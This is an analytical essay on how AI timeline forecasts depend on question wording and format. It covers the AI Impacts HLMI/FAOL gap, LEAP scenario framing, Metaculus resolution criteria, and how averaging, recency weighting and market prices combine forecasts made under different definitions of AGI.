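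The survey software randomly gave some participants a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others a question about full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one "better and more cheaply than human workers". In both questions, participants were instructed to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

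Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive before HLMI or not long after it. The participants' combined forecasts put FAOL much later than HLMI.

| Survey | Participants | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
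| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The researchers got these dates by fitting a curve to each participant's answers and averaging the curves. Both steps involve judgment calls (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*), but these are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 years in every survey.

The public mostly hears the earlier date. AI Impacts admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its headline forecast was "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the participants' view in a later survey, from 2024, as "sooner than we thought".

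### Where the gap could come from

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Participants may not have seen tasks and occupations as closely connected, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The FAOL question came at the end of a series in which participants first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and gave a date for that too.

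The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) suggests two more causes. Participants may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or they may have assumed that FAOL required companies to actually replace their workers.

Because the software assigned the questions at random, the gap can't be due to one question going to more cautious people. But everyone who got the FAOL definition also got the questions about occupations and received no instruction about disruption, so the survey can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

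The published dates suggest that the instruction about disruption isn't the main cause. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies about 30% by 2037. It gave FAOL only a 10% chance by 2037. If disruption explained this difference, participants would have to expect events such as wars and disasters to prevent or delay the milestone in about two-thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived by 2037. Few AI researchers are likely to expect that much disruption.

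The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. People who have just named the last job that machines will master, and dated it, would contradict themselves by giving an earlier date for all jobs. HLMI also depends on the last task that machines will master, but participants in the HLMI group were not asked to name it, so many may have imagined a typical task. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the HLMI group to name the last task before they give a date for HLMI.

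The two causes suggested in the preprint bear most directly on whether people answer the headline. The definition of HLMI covers "every task", including wiring a house, and the definition of FAOL excludes adoption. Anyone who left physical work out of HLMI or required adoption for FAOL was going by the name rather than the definition, since "machine intelligence" sounds like thinking and "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without workers.

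Professional readers have made the second mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question stated the opposite. Language models drafted most of their review and people checked the facts, but the error remained. Other forecasters have changed the definition of HLMI to fit its name. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task, and reports a median of 2030 from an earlier round of forecasts. That date and 2047 are both forecasts for "HLMI", but they come from different people and refer to different milestones.

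The participants may not have had a definite milestone in mind. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander thinks many of them made up an opinion on the spot. He compares them to respondents in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" than "homosexuals" serve in the military. The respondents presumably knew the words meant the same thing, but those without a settled view responded to the tone.

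Several facts support Alexander. Participants in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) were told that the whole survey would take about 15 minutes. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. The 2022 participants also predicted that AI would first play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although three judges agreed that a program had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended, and the judges credited it with five more milestones that participants had expected to take between four and ten years. Some participants may have held AI to a stricter standard than the judges did, but it is more likely that most answered quickly.

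According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's designers had test participants think aloud about what each question meant, and revised the questions accordingly. If respondents who read quickly still replaced the definitions with their own, better drafting alone probably won't solve the problem.

### Asking for a year or a probability

Part of the problem is the question format rather than the definition. AI Impacts asked half of its participants how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. It asked the other half for the chance of arrival within set numbers of years, which were 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. The two formats should give the same result. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the first question and "50%" to the second.

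In the 2023 survey, participants asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34. The headline date would have been about 2040 instead of 2047 if everyone had been asked for years, and about 2057 if everyone had been asked for probabilities. The 2016 survey had the same problem with image classification. Participants asked for years gave AI a 50% chance of managing it by 2020, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance by 2026.

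The definition of HLMI was the same in both formats, so different readings of it can't explain why one group expected to wait twice as long. This weakens the case that definitions explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. In 2023, forecasters expected FAOL in about 93 years and HLMI in about 24, a ratio of nearly four. If the format alone can double the expected wait, the rest of the questionnaire could produce much of that ratio even among people who picture the same event.

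The format also confused some participants. In 2023 the researchers discarded 555 answers from 206 people because the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible because a milestone reached within 10 years has also been reached within 20. Another 67 people gave probabilities that added up to 100 and gave falling probabilities in other answers, which suggests they were dividing 100% among the dates.

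Comparisons between years are safer than any single date, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged. In 2022 the combined estimate of the wait for HLMI was 37 years. In 2023 even the more cautious half of participants, those who gave probabilities, expected it in 34 years. AI researchers therefore came to expect HLMI sooner, although the survey is a poor guide to exactly when they expect it.

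### The same choice in software estimation

The surveys can't show which format is better, because HLMI hasn't arrived. Software projects finish, so researchers can compare forecasts in each format with the actual results. *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* (Jørgensen, 2004) compares two ways of asking developers how sure they are of an estimate. The traditional way is to ask for a minimum and maximum effort that have a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The alternative is to give developers a range, from half to twice their estimate, and ask how likely it is to contain the true figure.

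Jørgensen randomly divided 29 experienced developers and project managers from a Norwegian company into two groups, one for each request. They estimated ten past projects for practice, then 30 smaller tasks that a telecommunications company had already completed. They could consult records of five similar jobs, and they learned the actual effort after each estimate. He then tried both requests on 70 current projects at two other companies, again assigning the requests at random. For these projects, he split the alternative request into separate questions about the lower and upper limits.

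| | Traditional: stated confidence | Traditional: actually in range | Alternative: stated confidence | Alternative: actually in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice projects | 90% | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| Tasks 1 to 10 | 90% | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| Tasks 11 to 20 | 90% | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| Tasks 21 to 30 | 90% | 81% | 71% | 73% |
| Current projects | 90% | 74% | 88% | 87% |

People who chose their own ranges made them too narrow and were slow to learn from the results, while those who judged a given range were about right from the start. The second group's projects don't seem to have been easier, since their estimates were off by 36% on average, compared with 22% for the first group's.

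Jørgensen suggests two reasons. The first is that a manager who recalls that one past project in ten exceeded its estimate by more than half can give that as a probability immediately, but needs several more steps to turn it into a 90% range. The second is pride, since accepting somebody else's wide range as realistic is less embarrassing than giving one yourself. One developer told Jørgensen that giving a very wide range would indicate "a total lack of competence". He had some reason to worry, because managers rated developers who gave narrow ranges as more skilled, even after learning that those developers had been far too confident.

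The alternative request doesn't cure overconfidence. The programmers in Gruschke and Jørgensen's 2007 study also judged ranges the researchers chose and were still far too confident. In the 2004 field study, the alternative request didn't help developers tell which projects were the most uncertain. Jørgensen warns that the advantage may shrink or disappear for narrower ranges, where people are less confident.

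AGI has no past cases whose delays forecasters can look up, so they lose one of the two benefits Jørgensen describes. They may keep the other, since an expert may be reluctant to give a range from 2028 to 2110 but willing to say, if asked, that there is a 20% chance of waiting past 2080.

Jørgensen's request resembles the survey format that asks for probabilities, but his results don't show that the later HLMI dates from that format are more accurate. He tested whether people knew how uncertain their estimates were, not whether the estimates were too early or too late. In the image classification example, Alexander dates the achievement to 2021, which is much closer to the 2020 answer than to the 2026 one.

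### Slow, moderate or rapid

Members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, work harder than most survey participants. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. Yet the panel's questions led to a dispute about wording.

The institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

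In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025), Yarrow Bouchard argued that the wording could be causing these answers. Bouchard considered even the slow scenario a substantial advance, and the question had no option for less progress. Others in the discussion thought AI had already reached the slow scenario or was very close to it. If experts disagree in the same way, two of them can give the same answer while expecting very different amounts of progress.

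As Bouchard understood it, Benjamin Tereick replied that the answers showed no sign of a significant framing effect. One reasonable argument for this is that anyone who expected almost no progress would have had to choose the slow scenario as the closest match. If most of the experts had been such skeptics, the figure for slow should have been far higher than 28%.

Bouchard compared this reasoning to judging a drug without a control group, and was right that you can't measure the effect of a question's wording by asking only one version. If AI Impacts had asked only about HLMI, nobody would have known that asking about occupations would give a date 69 years later. But the lack of a control group doesn't show that the wording had a large effect, so calling it a "major flaw" goes beyond the evidence.

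Bouchard cited a 2023 publication by the same institute to show how large such effects can be. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they saw examples of unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers seem to have observed this effect only once. The participants were college-educated members of the public, judging an event that may be extremely unlikely. The wording of three scenarios for experts probably matters much less.

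A split-sample test could settle the dispute. The institute would randomly give half of the panel the original question and the other half a version with a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves. If experts are answering the descriptions, the probability they give the new scenario should come almost entirely from "slow", and "rapid" should stay near 23%. If "rapid" falls too, some experts must be spreading their answers across whatever options they see. Another version could keep the three descriptions but call them A, B and C, so that any change would be due to the words "slow", "moderate" and "rapid". With 150 experts in each half, and answers that typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, the test could detect a shift of about five points.

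Bouchard also noticed that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The two can be equal. For example, someone who sees a 51% chance of spectacular progress that every panelist will recognize, and otherwise expects no progress, should expect an average of 51% of panelists to choose rapid. But an expert who is certain that AI will end up between two scenarios, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, should answer 23% despite having no uncertainty about the technology. The published average doesn't distinguish a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose rapid from certainty that 23% of the panel will.

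According to an update quoted in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The people who made the original mistake had written the question themselves, which shows how easily people can go by the headline instead of the text.

### Who reads the fine print on Metaculus

Metaculus scores its users on what happens under the written criteria, which gives them a reason to read those criteria. Participants in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had no such reason, because they were offered $50 for completing it, whatever their answers. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening in the ordinary sense of its headline but only a 60% chance of meeting the criteria, perhaps because they also require somebody to publish a test. Under a scoring rule that penalizes the square of the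 error, a user who answers 60% expects a penalty of 0.24, and one who answers 90% expects 0.33. A user who makes this mistake on many questions will fall behind those who read the criteria.

Alexander, who knows some of these forecasters, says they put immense effort into "rules-lawyering the resolution criteria". Their comments show some of that effort. One of the site's top 100 forecasters wrote in 2022 that the main doubt about the weak AGI question was whether any single AI would take all the tests, rather than whether AI could pass them within a decade. Someone thinking only about the words "general AI" wouldn't have worried about that. Forum users and traders have also discussed the limit on SAT papers and the requirement for a single system.

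Other evidence is ambiguous or suggests that forecasters answer the headline word. Five people forecast when the Loebner Prize would award a silver medal even though the contest had ended, so they had probably not checked the facts behind the question. Alexander also observes that the forecasts for weak and strong AGI have mostly moved together, which he takes as a sign that they follow general AI progress rather than the particular tests. Both fell sharply around April 2022, when Google published a paper on its large language model PaLM. Several users commented that PaLM had made them more confident that larger models would keep improving. Users could reasonably have updated their forecasts for this reason whether they had studied the tests or read only the title.

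The evidence that Metaculus forecasters read the resolution criteria is very weak. It consists of one writer's impression and a few comments, and people who comment on the criteria are more likely than others to have read them. About 1,800 people have forecast when weak AGI will arrive, and the aggregate includes their forecasts whether they studied the criteria or only glanced at the title.

Forecasters also have less incentive to read the criteria carefully for AGI than for most questions. A forecaster who misreads a question about next month's inflation loses points next month and may be more careful afterwards, but someone who misread the strong AGI question when it opened has not yet lost points for it. Careful habits from short-term questions may carry over, and experienced forecasters are probably more careful than researchers answering a 15-minute survey. However, their scores on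 short-term questions don't show how closely they read this one.

Metaculus could test whether the title affects forecasts by randomly assigning new forecasters one of two titles for the same criteria. One group would see the current title of the weak AGI question, and the other would see "When will one AI system pass these four tests?" If the groups' medians were years apart, forecasters would be responding to the title as well as the criteria.

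## What mixed definitions do to an aggregate forecast

If some forecasters read the criteria of an AGI question and others go by its title, the platform still combines their answers into one date. That date may match no forecaster's view, and it can move even when nobody has changed their mind about AI.

### Two camps and one average

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average the probabilities. If a share *w*_d of forecasters uses reading *d*, and they give that milestone a chance *F*_d(*t*) of arriving within *t* years, the combined chance is

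*F*(*t*) = Σ *w*_d *F*_d(*t*)

where Σ means adding up over all the readings. Statisticians call this a linear pool.

Take a question on "AGI" that divides forecasters into two camps. The lenient camp gives its reading even odds of arriving within 2 years, and the strict camp gives its own even odds within 20. Both use an exponential curve, so that as long as the milestone hasn't arrived, its chance of arriving in the next year stays the same. With a median of *m* years, the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). For camps of equal size, the combined median is the *t* that solves

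½ · 2^(−*t*/2) + ½ · 2^(−*t*/20) = ½

which is about 5.2 years. Nobody in either camp believes this. The lenient camp is 84% sure that its milestone will have arrived by then and the strict camp gives its own only 16%, so the even odds are just the average of two lopsided opinions.

If one forecaster in five switches to the stricter reading, leaving 30% with the lenient one, the combined median becomes 10.2 years. The median moves about as much as it would if every forecaster doubled their expected wait. A journalist looking at the chart would probably report that forecasters had lost confidence in AI.

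The effect depends on how the platform combines the forecasts. It can take the median date, or it can average the dates, so that forecasts of 2 and 20 years become 11 years.

| Share using the lenient reading | Averaging probabilities | Median forecaster | Averaging dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.2 years | 2 years | 7.4 years |
| 51% | 5.0 years | 2 years | 10.8 years |
| 49% | 5.4 years | 20 years | 11.2 years |
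| 30% | 10.2 years | 20 years | 14.6 years |

The median forecast is at least a date that somebody believes, but it jumps by 18 years when the majority switches from one definition to the other. In a real crowd, people who use the same definition also disagree, which would make the change more gradual.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared averaging probabilities with averaging forecast values, using professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Both methods give the same mean (15.9 years for the two equal camps), but averaging the forecast values always gives a narrower forecast, which also performed better in their data. A narrower forecast can also be overconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, averaged forecast values in 49 studies of expert judgment,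 and in 28 of them a standard test would reject the result as statistically inaccurate.

Averaging probabilities has the opposite fault, because it tends to widen the forecast, as Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. They think this helps explain the method's success, since the forecasts people combine are often overconfident. But when the separate forecasts are already well calibrated, the average is too wide, as *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) explains for weather models. The average can also have several peaks, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field. If a lenient camp were sure the milestone would arrive in 1 to 3 years and an equally large strict camp were sure it would take 18 to 22, any date from 3 to 18 years would count as the combined median, although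 neither camp expects the milestone then.

None of this research was designed for people who are answering different questions. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* gives the closest advice, which is to average probabilities when the forecasts rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. Readings of "AGI" are mutually exclusive in this sense if a judge will eventually choose one of them. The formula above is then exactly right for the date of the verdict, provided that *w*_d is the probability that the judge will choose reading *d*. A platform that averages its users' forecasts instead weights each reading by the share of users who hold it, and there is no reason to expect that share to match the probability that the judge will choose it.

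### What Metaculus does with dates

Because Metaculus uses a recency-weighted median, its forecasts on yes-or-no questions might jump between camps. If forecasters were asked whether AGI will arrive within five years, the lenient camp in the example would answer 82% and the strict camp 16%, and the median would drop from 82% to 16% as the majority shifted from lenient to strict.

When users spread probability over a range of numbers or dates, Metaculus instead takes a weighted average of their probability curves. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Metaculus, describe this method in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*. *Metaculus and medians* explains that the headline date is the median of the averaged curve. Metaculus's AGI dates should therefore drift when readings change, as in the second column of the table.

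An aggregate forecast may drift quickly because newer forecasts get more weight. Metaculus keeps each user's latest forecast, sorts the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√*n*. If all of the roughly 1,800 forecasts on the weak AGI question still stand, the newest 42 have about 40% of the weight. If those 42 people all use the strict reading and the other forecasts are evenly split between the two camps in the example, the strict camp has 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, or 70%, of the weight. The combined median then rises from 5.2 to 10.2 years, so about 2% of the forecasters have nearly doubled it. The true number of standing forecasts is probably lower, because Metaculus now withdraws old ones by default unless users reaffirm them. Fewer people could then move the date as much. With 400 standing forecasts, the newest 20 would be enough.

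Recency weighting is useful because it lets the aggregate respond to news. But news about AI also brings in new users, and those who arrive after a headline about AGI may interpret the question differently from regular users.

Averaging also preserves probabilities that no well-informed person would defend. In the mpox study, 442 people made 1,275 forecasts on six questions, and McAndrew and colleagues gave them all equal weight. A week before the deadline for a question on total Canadian cases, the combined forecast still gave a 10% chance of 38 or fewer, although Canada already had 260. The researchers suspect that some users misjudged the logarithmic scale used to enter forecasts.

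The weak AGI forecast also looks odd, because in late October 2026 Metaculus still showed a lower quartile of 23 September, which had already passed. A past date could be sensible, because the answer is the date on which a system met the criteria, even if the administrators confirm it much later. Some forecasters may think that a system has already qualified, and others may not have updated. The published quartiles don't distinguish between them.

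### How much of the spread is about words

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a convenient measure of spread because it divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within readings + variance between the readings' means

The mean of an exponential wait is its median divided by 0.693, and its variance is the square of that mean. The lenient camp's wait therefore has a mean of 2.9 years and a variance of 8, while the strict camp's has a mean of 28.9 years and a variance of 832. If the camps are the same size, the average variance within a camp is 420. Each camp's mean is 13 years from the overall mean, so the variance between camps is 169. The total variance is 589, and about 29% of it comes from the difference in definitions.

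This share depends on the relative size of the two camps and on the scale used to measure the wait. If 70% of forecasters use the strict reading, the share falls to 19%. On a logarithmic scale, which suits waits that people misjudge by a factor rather than by a fixed number of years, an even split gives 45%.

Defining the milestone would make the forecast clearer, but it could also make it wider. The variance would fall from 589 to 8 if everyone adopted the lenient reading, but rise to 832 if everyone adopted the strict one. The 29% is the average reduction if each reading is equally likely to be adopted.

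Better knowledge of AI can't remove the part of the forecast's spread that comes from different readings of the milestone. If both camps learned exactly when AI would satisfy their own reading, the aggregate would still put half its probability on one date and half on the other. A shared definition would still leave much of the disagreement in place, even among people with similar training in the same organization, as Sarma and colleagues observe.

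Nobody can calculate the split for the Metaculus questions, because the site doesn't record which reading each forecaster has in mind.

### What a market price adds

Any market on a vague milestone can pay "yes" correctly or by mistake, just as the contracts on an OpenAI announcement can. Let *p* be the chance that the milestone arrives by the deadline, *r* the chance that the judge recognizes it if it does, and *f* the chance of a false "yes" if it doesn't. Ignoring interest, a share that pays one dollar is worth

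price = *p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

With *r* at 80% and *f* at 10%, a trader who gives the milestone a 60% chance should pay 48 cents for the chance of a correct "yes" and 4 cents for the chance of a false one, or 52 cents in total. A trader certain that the milestone will arrive should pay only 80 cents, and one certain that it won't should still pay 10. The price therefore moves only 7 cents for every 10-point change in the trader's probability.

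An outsider can estimate *p* from the price with *p* = (price − *f*)/(*r* − *f*), but only by assuming values for the judge's *r* and *f*. If the judge is reliable, with *r* at 95% and *f* at 2%, a price of 52 cents implies a 54% chance of the milestone. If the judge is cautious, with *r* at 60% and *f* at 5%, the same price implies 85%. A new statement by the judge can also move the price sharply without any news about AI.

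Markets also weight people by money rather than equally. *Metaculus and medians* considers this an advantage, because someone who knows a subject well can stake more, while on Metaculus a casual guess counts as much as an expert's. In a standard model, where traders maximize the long-run growth of their money, the price settles at the average belief weighted by wealth. If nine traders with $100 each believe 15% and a tenth with $900 believes 85%, the price is 50 cents. In a busy market, other people would bet against the tenth trader if the price looked wrong, but in a market with few traders, half the price may depend on how one person interprets "AGI".

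Distant deadlines weaken the incentive to correct such prices. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in five years is worth 78 cents today. Suppose a trader thinks a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving by then. A "No" share has a 95% chance of paying a dollar, so it is worth about 74 cents to the trader now. Because "Yes" and "No" shares together cost a dollar, buying "No" beats earning interest only when "Yes" costs more than 26 cents. Even if "Yes" sold for 20 cents, four times the trader's estimate, betting against it would earn less on average than a savings account. Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money they hold.

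### Do the Metaculus dates fit together?

Adding the Metaculus medians puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before strong AGI in November 2030. This order looks wrong, because a system that can match the best humans at everything should be able to pass the strong AGI tests. Strong AGI should therefore come first, or at the latest as soon as someone runs the tests on the superintelligent system.

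Part of the problem is that the medians of lopsided forecasts usually don't add up to the median of the total. Two independent exponential waits with medians of 10 months each have a combined median of about 24 months, not 20. A long delay in either wait makes the total long, and the other wait can't offset it because it can't be shorter than zero.

The Metaculus forecasts are even more lopsided, with an upper quartile of 117 months for the superintelligence question. If the two waits are independent and lognormal curves fitted to the published quartiles describe them well, the median for superintelligence is late 2031, about a year after strong AGI. The lower quartile for superintelligence is also later, at about August 2028 compared with March 2028 for strong AGI, so the contradiction disappears under these assumptions.

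The two waits are unlikely to be independent, because AI progress fast enough to bring weak AGI early would probably also shorten the next step. In the extreme case, where the waits are always short or long together, the medians add exactly and January 2030 is correct. The lower quartiles also add, so superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving by June 2027, more than nine months before strong AGI reaches the same chance. The truth is probably somewhere between independence and this extreme, and the strong AGI median also falls between the medians for those two cases.

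These numbers also come from different people. The much smaller group willing to forecast superintelligence may expect faster progress than the rest. Their forecasts for strong AGI might be much earlier than November 2030, in which case no one in the group is being inconsistent. Some may also count from when they think weak AGI exists rather than from when a system officially passes the tests.

A possible inconsistency of somewhat less than a year remains in the forecasts about fast progress, but differing definitions may explain even that. The strong AGI question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, and a judge might recognize a superintelligence from its designs and discoveries before anyone had built that robot.

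Metaculus could investigate this with conditional pairs, in which users forecast one event twice, first assuming that another event happens and then assuming that it doesn't. For example, they could give the chance of superintelligence by 2031 if weak AGI arrives by the end of 2027, and the chance if it doesn't. The difference would indicate how strongly forecasters link the two waits. However, half of the forecasts would never be scored, because Metaculus annuls the one in each pair whose condition turns out to be false.

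Astral Codex Ten identifies a "fatal flaw" in conditional markets, that two events can be correlated without one causing the other. If traders think an oil discovery would both boost the economy and help the Republicans win, the market's growth forecast under a Republican president will be higher whatever the party's policies. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a policy, but it doesn't matter for checking whether dates are consistent, since the arithmetic depends only on whether the waits tend to be short or long at the same time.

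### Keeping the readings apart

The most direct remedy is to ask a separate question for each reading. Metaculus has question groups, which put related questions on one page so that users can see when their forecasts conflict. But it doesn't require users to answer every question in a group, and it scores each question independently, so the forecasts can still conflict. More questions also mean fewer forecasters for each, and the superintelligence question shows how quickly people drop out. Separate questions won't help much if users still read only the titles, so each title would have to describe its reading and avoid the word "AGI".

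A platform that wants to keep a single number could ask forecasters for a date under each reading and the probability that the eventual judge will use that reading. These probabilities could replace the head counts in the formula. With two readings, each person would answer three questions instead of one. The platform could score the probabilities after a judge ruled, but if there is no judge, as with "AGI 2027", nobody could check them.

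It could also hold the weights fixed, as statisticians do when they track inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every month. With fixed equal weights, the example's median would have stayed at 5.2 years when a fifth of the forecasters switched readings, and any later change would have reflected a change in beliefs about AI. The median would still be a date that nobody believes, though, and somebody would have to choose the weights.

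The last option is to give up the single number and publish a separate estimate for each definition, such as "2 years on the lenient reading and 20 on the strict one". This summarizes the two camps most accurately, but people may take 2 to 20 years for a range of uncertainty, when the strict camp gives its milestone a 50% chance of taking longer than 20. Publishing each camp's interquartile range prevents this mistake. The lenient camp's runs from about 10 months to 4 years and the strict camp's from about 8 to 40 years, so the two don't overlap. Separate estimates also let readers pick whichever date suits them, as happened when the public heard the AI researchers' date for HLMI much more often than their date for FAOL.
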